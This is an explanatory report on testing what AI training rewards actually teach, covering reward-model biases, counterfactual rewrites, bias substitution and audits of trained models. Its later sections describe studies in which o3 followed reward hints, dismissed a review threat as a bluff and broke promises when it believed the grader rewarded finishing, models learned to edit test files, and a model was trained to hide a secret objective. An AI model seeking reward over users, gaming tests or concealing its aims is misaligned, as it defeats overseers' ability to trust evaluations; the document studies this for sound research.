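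Suppose a company sells software that flags signs of stroke on brain scans and plans to retrain it once a year on scans from new types of scanner. Its plan might state that each new version must find at least 95% of the strokes in a fixed set of 1,000 scans that doctors have already diagnosed, and that the company will not release a version that falls short. The company has to write this before it retrains the software, a new version can fail the test, and an outside body has a copy of the original plan.

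Such a plan is more like a registration, in its timing and in having an outside reader, than Reward Reports or the EU documentation are. It also resembles the staged rules developers could use to make changes during a training run, and both cover only foreseeable changes.

The plan is meant to keep the device safe and effective, so the maker doesn't have to explain what the training signal rewards or which features the software will learn to use. Suppose hospitals use the new portable scanner mainly for patients who are too ill to move, and these patients have more strokes. The software could learn to treat the portable scanner's slightly grainier images as a sign of stroke. If the 1,000 test scans came from the same hospitals, this shortcut could help the software pass.

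The company could turn its plan into something like a registration by naming image grain as a rival feature and adding a test for it. It might make each test scan look like one from the portable machine without changing the anatomy, then predict that the software's output will change in fewer than 1% of cases. This model test with counterfactual pairs could expose the shortcut, which a test of overall accuracy could miss.

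### Specifications of the desired behavior

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave, including how they should handle conflicting instructions and which limits users can't override. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Spec "an interface, not an implementation". The Spec deliberately leaves out training methods because they may change while the desired behavior stays the same. For example, it states that a model should help someone write a business plan for a tobacco company without first demanding an ethical justification, but it doesn't specify which demonstrations or rewards are supposed to teach this, or what else those signals might reward.

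A specification still helps developers write a registration, because it describes the behavior to aim for. The Spec also contains short examples, usually with one compliant answer and one noncompliant answer. Developers could check that their grader scores the compliant answer higher, but the two answers often differ in several ways. In the tobacco example, one answer supplies a plan and the other asks ethical questions, so a grader could score the compliant answer higher because it is less judgmental or only because it looks more complete. Developers would have to turn such examples into counterfactual pairs before using them for this check.

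OpenAI revised the Model Spec in October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the new version organizes the guidance around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimization. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the revision also drops most of the style rules. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers and don't show what to do in difficult cases. This is also a problem for training, because if all five values favor the same answer, a model that gives it could be following any of them, as in the CoinRun problem.

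Mowshowitz quotes a passage that contrasts understanding what people want with a model that "optimizes for immediate approval". Immediate approval is an obvious rival feature for any reward based on users' ratings. To turn this into a registered prediction, OpenAI would have to name a particular reward, state how much approval alone may raise it, and describe a case where a user would approve of the wrong answer.

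OpenAI also tests its models against the Spec. With its March 2026 post, it released a small set of scenarios meant to cover as many of the Spec's statements as possible. Newer models complied more often. OpenAI believes most of this improvement is real and a small part comes from judging older models by more recent policies. These tests measure whether a model behaves as intended, but not which signal taught it to or whether it does so for the intended reason. OpenAI acknowledges this gap. One reason it gives for models departing from the Spec is that they gave right answers in training "for unintended reasons".

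In the same post, OpenAI links one behavior to a type of signal, but only in hindsight. OpenAI used the Spec to advise earlier models to show their work before answering difficult calculations, and it writes that current models learn to do so through reinforcement learning. The company could have predicted this before training and named the reward responsible. Because it made the claim afterwards, the claim is an explanation that still needs a new test.

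Anthropic's equivalent, *Claude's constitution*, has a more direct role in training. OpenAI writes its Spec primarily for people, whereas Anthropic writes the constitution primarily for its Claude models. Askell and Carlsmith, its main authors, describe it as crucial to training and write that its content directly shapes Claude's behavior, so it is partly an input to training as well as a description of the goal. However, a statement of the desired values does not specify what each set of demonstrations or each grader contributes. Jose and Stastny's synthetic documents changed what a model said but did not prevent its misbehavior, which is a reason to distinguish the desired values from what each part of training contributes.

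Anthropic promises to be open about where Claude's behavior differs from what the company intended, for example in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Readers can compare these disclosures with the constitution. But a system card comes out after training, so a company can use it to explain a difference without having predicted which training signal might cause it.

### Forecasts published before training

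As of December 2026, no developer appears to publicly predict, before training, which features a particular signal will reward and what the model will learn from it. Companies may record such predictions privately, but outsiders can't check them against the finished model.

At least one project has published a different kind of forecast. The Marin team predicted the loss of a large training run before starting it (Liang, 2026, *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*). The model had 129 billion parameters, of which it used 16 billion at a time, and training took about 10²³ calculations. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The team forecast a loss of 2.252, and the finished model's loss was lower.

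Anyone could compare the forecast with the result, and the forecast could have been wrong. A model that beats the forecast does better than expected, but this supports the forecasting method only if the difference is small. A registration would therefore need to state a margin of error in both directions. Marin also has a public place for such records, its *Selected Experiment Reports*, which links experiments to entries in its code repository and often adds a conclusion, such as which way of dividing text into tokens worked best.

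A forecast of the loss covers only how well a model will predict text overall, so Marin's forecast could come true no matter which features its model learned.

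## Testing what the signal rewards

Developers can test the first link of a causal story, from the output to the reward, before training begins. The obvious test, comparing the average reward of answers that have a feature with that of answers that lack it, can be badly misleading. Suppose a grader gives well-supported answers 0.9 and poorly supported ones 0.3, whatever their length. If 80 of 100 long answers and 40 of 100 short ones are well supported, the long answers average 0.78 and the short ones 0.54, so length appears to add 0.24 to the reward even though it has no effect.

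### The effect of a single feature

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, borrow a better measure from medical statistics, the average treatment effect. Let X be a prompt, R the reward, and W a feature that an answer either has (1) or lacks (0). Y(1) and Y(0) are two versions of the same answer that differ only in that feature. The effect of the feature on the reward is

E[R(X, Y(1)) − R(X, Y(0))],

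where E stands for the average over prompts and answers. Comparing two groups of answers estimates something else:

E[R(X, Y) | W = 1] − E[R(X, Y) | W = 0].

This is a correlation, so it includes the effect of anything that accompanies W in the data. In the example above, the effect of length is 0, but the correlational figure is 0.24.

A feature's effect on the reward can differ between answers that already have the feature and answers that lack it. Cutting the padding from long answers might lower the reward only slightly, while padding short ones might raise it a lot. If the starting model writes short answers, the gain from padding matters more, so a registration should state which answers the test starts from. An average can also hide opposite effects. If extra length raises the reward by 0.2 on hard questions and lowers it by 0.2 on easy ones, the average over an equal mix is zero,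 but training could still teach the model to pad its answers to hard questions.

### Rewriting an answer twice

A data set normally contains only one version of each answer, so Reber and colleagues have a language model write the other, instructing it to change one feature and nothing else. The instruction also defines the feature. "More helpful" and "more helpful, with additional relevant information" produce different rewrites, so they test different things.

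Language models don't follow such instructions exactly. Reber and colleagues took movie reviews that began with a vowel, scrambled the spelling of 30% of the words, and asked GPT-4o to make the reviews begin with a consonant. GPT-4o also fixed the spelling. One review's reward rose from −7.6 to −5.6, which would suggest that the reward model penalizes opening vowels. When GPT-4o rewrote the new version to begin with a vowel again, the reward stayed at −5.6. Both rewrites have clean spelling, so the difference between their rewards, zero, is a much better estimate of the vowel's effect.

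To generalize this comparison, the method has a language model rewrite each answer twice, first flipping the feature and then flipping it back. The calculation uses only these rewrites, not the original answer. The estimated effect is the average reward of the rewrites that have the feature minus the average reward of their partners that lack it. Changes the language model makes to every text, such as correcting typos or tidying the layout, appear in both rewrites and cancel out.

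Reber and colleagues checked this by adding more and more typos to the reviews that began with a vowel. Comparing groups and comparing originals with single rewrites both showed a growing penalty for vowels, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero. They also replaced the reward model with a program that judges whether a review is positive, whose output should not depend on length, and selected the reviews so that long ones were increasingly likely to be positive. Comparing groups then showed a large effect of length. The single-rewrite estimate did much better but drifted as the imbalance grew, and the double-rewrite estimate again stayed near zero.

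They also prove that the estimate is right on average if two conditions hold. The rewriter's unwanted changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effect on the reward must simply add to the feature's effect. Rewriting for length could easily violate the first condition. A language model may add facts when it lengthens an answer and drop facts when it shortens one, and rewriting twice does not cancel this, because the long version always has more facts than the short one. The fictional company with the citation grader avoids part of the problem by lengthening answers only with restatements of claims they already make.

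On several highly rated public reward models, comparing groups gave much larger effects for length, complexity and helpfulness than rewriting twice did. One of these models was built to correct several biases in an earlier one, including length bias. The double rewrite suggests that the improvement on length was smaller than it looked and that the newer model may now penalize complexity. Reber and colleagues suspect that much of the reported length bias in reward models comes from how people measured it. Rewriting each of 25,000 reviews twice cost them about $60, so 500 pairs would cost little more than a dollar.

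### A verdict on the citation grader

The fictional company can now run its four registered signal tests. For the tone test, it compares a confident rewrite with a neutral rewrite of the same answer, so that both include any polish the rewriter adds. While preparing the pairs, an engineer also tries an unregistered change, adding a citation that points to an irrelevant passage. The results below are invented.

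| Change to the answer | Average change in reward | 95% interval | Registered prediction | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace supporting passages with ones that don't support the claims | −0.61 | −0.64 to −0.58 | Falls by at least 0.50 | Pass |
| Add three citations that repeat support already given | +0.08 | +0.06 to +0.10 | Changes by less than 0.05 | Fail |
| Make the answer half as long again | +0.02 | 0.00 to +0.04 | Changes by less than 0.05 | Pass, after doubling the sample |
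| Make the tone more confident | +0.01 | −0.01 to +0.03 | Changes by less than 0.05 | Pass |
| Add one citation to an irrelevant passage | +0.06 | +0.04 to +0.08 | None | Exploratory |

Real support raises the score by about 0.61, so the grader does reward what the company intended. It also rewards citations that add nothing. A test of real support alone would have missed this, because a signal can reward the intended feature and a rival at the same time.

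The first 500 pairs for length gave +0.03, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.06 that crossed the limit. The company used its one permitted extension, and the result for all 1,000 pairs fell inside the limit.

The failed test blocks training under the company's rules. Although 0.08 is small next to 0.61, training may favor the easier gain, because a model can always add another citation but can't always find a passage that supports its claim. The next registration can include the result for the irrelevant citation as a prediction.

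### Audits of real reward models

Some audits start only after something goes wrong, as when OpenAI traced its models' goblin habit to a reward. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) instead started with a suspected rival feature, Markdown, the symbols that produce headings, bold type and lists. They had GPT-4.1 mini write 500 answers in Markdown and then remove the symbols without changing the words. A manual check of 50 pairs found no change in content. The Markdown version's score minus the plain version's score gives the effect of formatting on each answer.

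Sun and colleagues used the pairs and a sparse autoencoder to find the preference inside the reward models. A sparse autoencoder breaks a network's internal activity into many components, only a few of which are active at once, and people can often tell what a component responds to. The team switched off the ten components that reacted most strongly and consistently to Markdown, then tested six reward models on RM-Bench, a benchmark in which the model has to score a correct answer above an incorrect one.

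| Formatting of the two answers | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| The incorrect answer has better formatting | +7.3 points |
| Both have the same formatting | −1.0 point |
| The correct answer has better formatting | −5.1 points |

This pattern would be expected if the reward models had been using formatting as a shortcut, since the shortcut had helped them whenever the better-looking answer was also correct. The repair was only partial, because where the incorrect answer looked better, the corrected models were right between 44.2% and 61.0% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. A cruder repair, which subtracted the average difference in internal activity between the two formats, lowered overall accuracy to between 47.6% and 59.5%, probably because it also removed information about content. Sun and colleagues also added polite phrases to incorrect answers, which lowered one reward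 model's accuracy from 65.5% to 61.0%. The same kind of repair then raised it to 66.0%.

Developers who don't yet know which rival features to suspect can search the preference data. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) had a language model read examples without their labels and propose surface patterns, each written as a line of code that returns true or false. They kept the patterns that predicted the label in one part of the data and again in another. One of the data sets was RewardBench 2, a collection of preferred and rejected answers for testing reward models. An odds ratio of 6 in the table below means the odds of the outcome are six times as high with the pattern as without it.

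| Part of the benchmark | Pattern | Outcome it predicts | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Refusal phrase after a prompt about personal information | Preferred | 161 |
| Math | "Let me help you solve this step by step" | Preferred | 22.7 |
| Focus (staying on topic) | More than 300 words | Rejected | 6.39 |
| Factuality | Markdown headings | Preferred | 2.83 |
| Precise instruction-following | None of 95 candidates | – | – |

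Long answers mostly lost in the Focus data. Developers usually worry about the opposite problem, that reward models give too much reward for length, which is the best-known bias of these models.

These figures describe only the data, because Ravuru and Srivastava didn't test a reward model on it. A model doesn't necessarily learn every pattern in its training data. The researchers showed this with two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Ten patterns predicted the right label. When the researchers edited the patterns out while keeping the meaning, BERT's predictions changed for nine of them and RoBERTa's for six. Removing one pattern with an odds ratio of 10 changed neither model's predictions. In two sets of reviews labeled as positive or negative, the edits had no significant effect for any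 of the 13 patterns tested.

This kind of search is therefore a good way to find rival features for a registration, but a signal test is still needed to show whether the grader responds to them. The edits also sometimes change the correct label, as six did in a check of 100, and Ravuru and Srivastava concede that no edit can hold everything else fixed.

### Who decides what is spurious

A model that declines to reveal someone's personal details is probably doing what the benchmark's makers wanted, and refusing normally involves using refusal phrases. The high odds ratio of 161 for these phrases therefore doesn't necessarily indicate a shortcut. The calculation can't distinguish a shortcut from intended behavior.

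*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang et al., 2026) calls a feature spurious when it predicts people's preferences by some route other than the quality of the work, such as how the data was collected. It argues that statistics alone can't identify these features, because quality can't be measured directly and so no calculation from the texts, features and preferences can determine which route a correlation takes. Even with a complete causal graph listing the routes, somebody would still have to decide which of them count as quality. For example, long stories may get more votes because readers enjoy the extra detail, but whether that makes length a merit depends on what the developers mean by a good story.

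Their own audit combines tests with such a decision. One test scores each text again with its words in random order. If a criterion meant to measure the quality of an argument still predicts votes from the scrambled text, it must be picking up vocabulary or length. Other tests check whether a criterion still works among texts of similar length or from the same period. A language model then classifies the feature as quality or as incidental, citing the test results, and a second model settles disagreements. Spangher and colleagues say this last step is not a test and that no test can replace it. Its purpose, like that of a registration, is to make the decision "explicit, recorded, and open to challenge".

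To validate the audit, they added a footnote mark to 55% of popular jokes and 15% of unpopular ones. The audit flagged both criteria that detected the mark, including one disguised as a point of comic technique, and wrongly flagged none of the 112 genuine criteria. This was an easy case because nobody thinks a footnote mark makes a joke funnier. People could reasonably disagree about whether a confident tone is a sign of quality, and a language model that judges this is applying somebody's idea of quality, even if nobody has written it down.

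Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, reach a similar point mathematically. They assume that hidden factors produce each text, some of them intended and some spurious. Under this assumption, a learner can separate the two if developers name a measurable stand-in for the spurious factors, such as length. The method then keeps only the factors that are statistically independent of the stand-in. This is a drastic choice because complete answers tend to be long, so the method could discard completeness along with padding.

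The learner can also do without a stand-in if it has several labelers who differ enough. Every labeler must care about all the intended factors, and no spurious factor may influence all of them. If every labeler prefers a confident tone, the learner can't distinguish confidence from an intended factor, and adding labelers with the same preference doesn't help. Ng and colleagues prove these results under further assumptions, some of which are hard to check for real text, but the limit on shared preferences is intuitive. Identifying a bias that every labeler shares requires a statement from outside the data.

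### Correcting one bias can create another

After the failed test, the fictional company might subtract a small amount from the reward for every citation. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reward Bias Substitution* how this kind of repair can go wrong. Rival features tend to occur together, so when developers stop rewarding one, the model may learn to exploit another.

They showed this with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, and a public reward model. During reinforcement learning, they subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from an answer's reward for every 100 tokens (words or parts of words) it contained. They trained four models at each setting. The table compares the models trained with no penalty to those trained with the 8-point penalty.

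| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence the model states | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a developer who checked only length and a multiple-choice benchmark would have reported a success. Training without the penalty didn't change confidence or trivia accuracy, so the penalty probably caused the rise in confidence and the fall in trivia accuracy. Lamparth and colleagues explain that hedges take up words, so a penalty on length discourages them, and that reward models tend to favor answers that sound confident. However, the rise in confidence was small and the fall in accuracy was large, so some of the fall may have a simpler cause, such as shorter answers leaving less room to work toward a fact.

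A training signal could also teach flattery instead of the intended behavior. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 replies by eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Replies that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't, after adjusting for the model and the prompt. A penalty on length could therefore favor flattery, although the training experiment found no significant increase in it.

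Testing a signal on a fixed set of answers can miss all this. Lamparth and colleagues prove that scores on such a set can't in general distinguish a successful correction from a substitution, or from an overcorrection that removes something useful as well as the bias. This holds even if the auditor knows the true quality of every answer. In their proof, the reward, the correction and the audited answers stay the same, and only the starting model varies. The audit gives the same result every time, but training has different results because each starting model writes different answers for the reward to score. Similarly, the feeding reward that Tien and colleagues trained did well on new comparisons but badly in use.

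Published corrections show the same weakness. One method estimates how the reward rises with length and subtracts the trend. Lamparth and colleagues applied it to five reward models. When they pooled the answers to all the prompts in one set, the average strength of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, four of the five models now favored shorter answers, and for three of them the correlation was stronger than before the correction. The second result matters more because common training methods compare answers to the same prompt. Of 30 published works on such corrections, Lamparth and colleagues found none that reported enough to rule out substitution.

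A registration that lists only one rival feature could therefore mislead its readers. The company might register that extra citations will no longer raise the reward, pass that test, and still train a model that bluffs. Lamparth and colleagues recommend checking the answers that the corrected reward selects, using two different starting models and tracking at least length, confidence and flattery. Developers can do this without a full training run by using best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N answers to each question and the developers keep the one with the highest reward.

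The fictional company could draw 16 answers to each of 500 questions and select the best under the old grader and again under the corrected one. It would register in advance that the corrected grader's selections should have fewer citations, the same length and tone, and at least as many supported claims, as judged by people who check the passages. It could repeat the comparison during training with the model's latest answers. Even if the results matched these predictions, the company could rule out substitution only among the features it measured.

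### The part of quality that nobody can write down

All these tests need a feature that somebody can name. Spangher and colleagues tried to measure how much of human preference such features leave out. They collected 2.8 million texts and 317 million judgments that people had made in everyday activities, such as accepting a paper, merging code or voting for a joke. For each of 42 tasks, they built several models to predict the judgments. One used only checks that a program can run, such as whether the code passes its tests. Another added written criteria, which a language model applied to each text. The fullest one also learned directly from the texts and judgments, without being told what to look for.

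Their measure of accuracy is the chance that a model ranks a preferred text above a non-preferred one, so guessing scores 0.5. For votes on short stories, the written criteria and programs scored 0.665 and the full model scored 0.792. The criteria and programs therefore captured (0.665 − 0.5) / (0.792 − 0.5), or about 57%, of the preference that the full model could predict. Creative writing and peer review had the largest gaps, at 34–39%, but gaps reached up to 26% on some math tasks and 28% on some coding tasks. Gaps tended to be larger where more people took part in each judgment.

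It is uncertain how much of this gap can't be put into words, and Spangher and colleagues don't claim to have measured tacit knowledge, the kind people have but can't state. On 13 tasks, the average unexplained share fell from 38% to 21% when they added criteria found by other methods and an allowance for any still undiscovered. The full model may also use shortcuts. When they removed everything in its scores that known spurious features could predict, it still beat the written criteria in only three of 13 tasks. They consider this test too harsh, because it also removes real quality that goes with length or style. The case for a tacit part is strongest for short stories, where the full model kept a clear lead even after this removal.

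If the gap is real, it affects training. When the full model and the written criteria disagreed about which paper in a group would be cited most, the full model was right 4.4 times as often. For stories and answers written by language models, the text the full model ranked highest was at about the 70th percentile by the written criteria, while the text the criteria ranked highest was at only about the 60th percentile by the full model. Choosing by the written criteria seems to lose more of the unwritten part than choosing by the full model loses of the written part, though Spangher and colleagues compared rankings and did not train a model on either.

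Counterfactual pairs are also less reliable when the quality being judged is tacit. Spangher and colleagues excluded free rewriting from their audit because no one can verify that an edit preserved a quality that people can't name. A rewrite meant only to make a story's narrator more confident might also spoil the story's rhythm, and the developers would wrongly attribute the lower reward to the narrator's confidence.

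A causal story can still be useful when developers can't fully describe quality. The rival features that worry them most, such as length, formatting, flattery and tone, are fairly easy to name, so the registration can state what the signal should not reward even if it only partly describes what the signal should reward. Developers can also define the intended feature by people's choices. For a reward meant to improve short stories, they might predict that the grader will pick the same story as a panel of experienced editors in at least 75% of new pairs. They can test that prediction without explaining what makes a story good. Quality is much easier to describe for the citation grader, since people can mostly explain what makes a passage support a claim.

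Developers could also measure how much of the grader's scoring their named features explain. A large unexplained part might reflect taste or a shortcut nobody has thought of. To find out, they could collect pairs of answers that match on every named feature but get different rewards, and ask people which they prefer. If people mostly prefer the answers the grader scored higher, the unexplained part probably includes some real quality. If they are indifferent, a hidden shortcut is more likely. The check fails when the people share the grader's bias, so the developers should choose judges who did not label its training data.

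## Testing what the trained model learned

Once developers have trained a model, they can test the second link of the causal story, from the reward to what the model learned. They need cases where the intended feature and a rival feature lead to different behavior, such as CoinRun levels with the coin moved. They also need to run the same cases on the starting model, because the training signal can't have taught a habit the model already had.

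### Before and after training

Suppose the fictional company repairs its citation grader so that redundant citations no longer raise the reward. It files a new registration with the same five model tests, passes the signal tests and trains its model. It then runs each model test on 500 new questions, with these invented results:

| Test | Starting model | Trained model (95% interval) | Registered prediction | Verdict |
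|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer one supporting passage among five | 71% cite only that passage | 94% (92% to 96%) | At least 90% | Pass |
| Ask questions that one sentence can answer | Median of 42 words | 45 words, or 7% longer (2% to 12%) | Less than 20% longer | Pass |
| Ask questions that the documents leave open | 64% acknowledge this | 79% (75% to 83%) | At least 85% | Fail |
| Mention in the prompt that the grader counts citations | 4% more citations | 31% more (24% to 38%) | Changes by less than 10% | Fail |
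| Remove the training instructions | Share of supported claims falls by 12 points | Falls by 2 points (0 to 4) | Falls by less than 5 points | Pass |

The trained model bluffed on 21% of the open questions, so the company's prediction was wrong. But the starting model had bluffed on 36%, so the training helped, though less than the company expected. If the starting model had bluffed on 10%, the same result would suggest that the training had taught the model to bluff. Likewise, if the starting model had already cited only the right passage in 94% of its answers, the trained model's passing score on that test would be no evidence that the signal taught it to do so.

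This comparison measures the effect of the whole training run, including the questions, the instructions and the reward. To isolate the reward's effect, the company could train another copy of the model on the same questions with the scores shuffled among the answers.

The remark about the grader had little effect on the starting model but a large effect on the trained model. The trained model may have failed because it read the remark as a request, so a further test is needed.

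### How many questions a test needs

Let p₁ and p₂ be the true rates of some behavior in two models. If each model gets its own set of n questions, a standard approximation for the number required is

n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The factor 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², which gives the company an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level.

| True rates | Questions per model |
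|---|---|
| 90% and 80% | 200 |
| 90% and 85% | 680 |
| 90% and 88% | 3,800 |
| 90% and 89% | 14,700 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many questions. The company needs fewer questions if it gives both models the same ones, because then only the questions on which the models behave differently affect the comparison. Suppose that only the trained model behaves correctly on 7% of the questions, and only the starting model does on 2%. Fewer than 300 shared questions are enough to detect this 5-point difference. But the questions must differ in more than wording, since 500 rewordings of one question are closer to a single test case than to 500.

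A registered limit has the same problem when the true rate is close to it. If the model cites only the right passage 92% of the time and the limit is 90%, the company needs about 1,450 questions for an 80% chance of a clear pass. Its rules allow 500 questions, or 1,000 after the one permitted doubling, so the result could easily be inconclusive even if the prediction is accurate. The company should have decided how large a difference mattered before it settled on 500.

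### Hints about reward in the prompt

The simplest way to look for reward-seeking is to give a model an instruction that conflicts with a hint about the reward, as in the company's test. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a very small version, in which the prompt gives an instruction and a separate field hints that an odd number will earn a reward. The researchers ran this test on versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, from early and late in a stage of reinforcement learning that focused on capabilities. The late version followed the hint more often than the early version or the released o3.

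Variations on the prompt ruled out some simple explanations. The model didn't follow the hint when the field had a name such as "cost" or "loss", so it wasn't just acting on any conspicuous detail. By the end of this stage, it even decoded and followed a hint written in Brainfuck, a notoriously hard-to-read programming language. The model still sometimes followed the hint when the prompt said that doing so would be misaligned, or that a person would review its reasoning.

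In some cases the model reasoned that the threat of review was a bluff. Any test that puts information about the grader in the prompt has this weakness, because researchers can't control whether the model believes what it reads. A model may also recognize the conflict as a test and side with the user because it expects the test's grader to reward that.

### Planting opposite beliefs

In July 2026, researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, published *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), which treats reward-seeking as a matter of degree. To measure it, they train two copies of a model to hold opposite beliefs about what the grader rewards and compare what the copies do.

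The researchers plant the beliefs with synthetic documents, such as news articles, company memos and style guides, that treat an invented fact as true. The documents for one copy of the model might describe a grader that rewards list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, and users who prefer longer for-loops. The other copy's documents reverse the two preferences. Each side of the conflict has about 4,600 documents. The documents describe what the grader and the users want but never show an AI model acting on those preferences, because the model being trained could copy that behavior.

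The researchers first tried giving the model one new belief at a time, which didn't work. They had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents saying that European law required comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership would want to follow the law, so it used comprehensions. A model that cares only about users could similarly infer that users like whatever the grader rewards. Making the model believe that the grader rewards something users dislike removes this ambiguity.

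Let f be one coding style and ¬f its opposite, G the grader, and D the users or developers who disagree with it. Højmark and colleagues define

grader gap = rate_f(G_f, D_¬f) − rate_f(G_¬f, D_f).

The grader gap is how often the model uses style f after learning that the grader prefers f and the other party prefers ¬f, minus how often it uses f after learning the reverse. If a model writes comprehensions 70% of the time when the grader prefers them and 40% of the time when the users do, its grader gap is 30 points. A general tendency to write comprehensions would raise both rates and cancel out. A gap near zero means that neither party has more influence, and a negative gap means that the other party has more influence than the grader.

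A rate close to 0% or 100% can't move far, so the researchers convert each rate R to its log-odds, ln(R / (1 − R)), before averaging over several tests. On this scale, a rise from 98% to 99% counts for more than a rise from 50% to 60%.

### The rise during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four saved versions of o3 from the same capabilities-focused stage, before any safety training. They used three neutral choices of coding style and four parties whose preferences could conflict: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. They trained 36 copies of each version, one for each combination of style choice, pair of parties and direction of belief, then tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks.

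On average, the later versions sided with the grader more strongly against each of the other three parties. Their preferences among those three parties changed much less. If the later versions had become more responsive to any authority's preferences, those differences should have grown too. The shift toward the grader was clear on short Python problems and on a task about keeping a promise. It was smaller on a set of ethical dilemmas and on longer programming exercises, and uncertain or slightly negative in some pairings. The models may have sought reward less on those tasks, or they may have recalled the planted beliefs less often.

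Coding style is harmless, so the researchers also tested honesty. In the promise-keeping task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but it can't complete the assignment without that tool. The documents described either a grader that rewards finishing the task and leadership that wants honesty, or the reverse. The table shows how often the models broke their promise in about 300 attempts per condition.

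| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke its promise much less often when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. When it believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task, it broke its promise about as often as it had before reading any documents. A good score on an honesty test could therefore reflect a belief about the grader that may not hold elsewhere. In the early version, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking, probably because both discussed honesty at length.

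The documents described situations much like this task, which may have made the planted beliefs especially easy to apply. But the same copies showed a similar pattern on a second task, in which the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator. These results all come from one training run, so they show that reward-seeking can grow during reinforcement learning but not how often it does.

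### Checks on models with known aims

Researchers need to check a measure like this on models whose aims they already know. Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI: one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, each version favored the party it had learned to please. When the choice was between comprehensions and loops, the version trained to please the grader showed an 81-point gap in favor of the grader over the users.

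The measure did less well on the version meant to please users. On the other three sets of tasks, its results slightly favored the grader over the users. The researchers point out that the original model already favored the grader and that this version had learned its aim least firmly. Its gaps had also moved toward the users compared with the original model's. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers reached it after seeing the result, so it would count as exploratory in a registration.

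Two more models came from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, which had trained them on coding tasks until they learned to pass by editing the test files. The researchers had no part in that training. They measured the gap between the grader and each of the other three parties on comprehensions in short Python problems, then averaged the gaps.

| Model | Gap before training in reward hacking | Gap afterwards |
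|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model | 2 points | 15 points |

These figures fit Redwood's earlier impression that gpt-oss-120b learned to seek reward faster and more openly than Kimi. The planted documents never mentioned editing test files. If the models had learned only to edit test files, a change in the coding style the grader favored should not have affected them so much. On the promise-keeping task, though, Kimi's gaps were small or negative, with wide margins of error.

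A small gap is harder to interpret than a large one. The researchers had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before the models reliably used the planted beliefs, so a new model might show no gap because the method failed. The extra training could also change more than the intended belief, and the researchers did not compare the copies with the original models across a broad range of unrelated prompts. Differences between the two parties' documents, such as how believable they are, could bias the size of a gap, but are less likely to explain a change in the gap between two versions of a model trained on the same documents.

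The fictional company could use this method to follow up its failed test. It would teach one copy of its model that the grader prefers many citations and users prefer few, and teach another copy the reverse. Suppose 58% of the first copy's answers and 33% of the second's have more than three citations, a gap of 25 points, and the same procedure applied to the starting model gives a gap of 3 points. This would be much better evidence of reward-seeking than the remark in the prompt, because training that only made the model more eager to serve users should have shifted the gap in the opposite direction. With 300 answers from each copy, the company would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 11 points.

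### Auditing without a causal story

The contrastive method tests an existing hypothesis, but an auditor may start with a model that behaves oddly and no idea why. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, a 2025 study from Anthropic, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues built a model with a secret aim and had four teams investigate it.

They started with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, and trained it on synthetic documents about 52 errors that reward models supposedly make. According to one document, reward models favor recipes that contain chocolate, even where it doesn't belong. They then used demonstrations and reinforcement learning to teach the model to exploit 47 of these errors, and removed examples where the other five could apply. Finally, they trained it to conceal what it was doing.

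The researchers knew which aim they were trying to instill, so they could test for it directly. A model that had only learned 47 habits should not exploit the five held-out errors, but this one did. It also exploited new errors described in news articles that were included in the prompt but unrelated to the question. It followed these articles more often than articles about the preferences of other groups, such as mathematicians, so it had not just become more suggestible. This behavior was much rarer when the researchers left out the synthetic documents. Evidently, the model's beliefs about reward models led it to exploit errors that training had never rewarded it for exploiting.

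The four teams knew none of this. They could explore the model freely at first. The plan was then to show them one odd habit, ending poems with a verse about the poem itself, and ask what caused it. This habit was one of the five held-out errors. To succeed, a team had to trace it to the supposed errors in reward models and list more than 90% of them.

| Team | Access | How it found the answer | Total working hours |
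|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model and training data | Examined the model's internal components | 1.5 |
| 2 | Model and training data | Examined internal components and wrote the start of the model's replies for it | 31 |
| 3 | Model and training data, but no sparse autoencoders | Wrote the start of the model's replies, then searched the data for keywords | 10 |
| 4 | Conversations with the model only | Did not find it | More than 70 |

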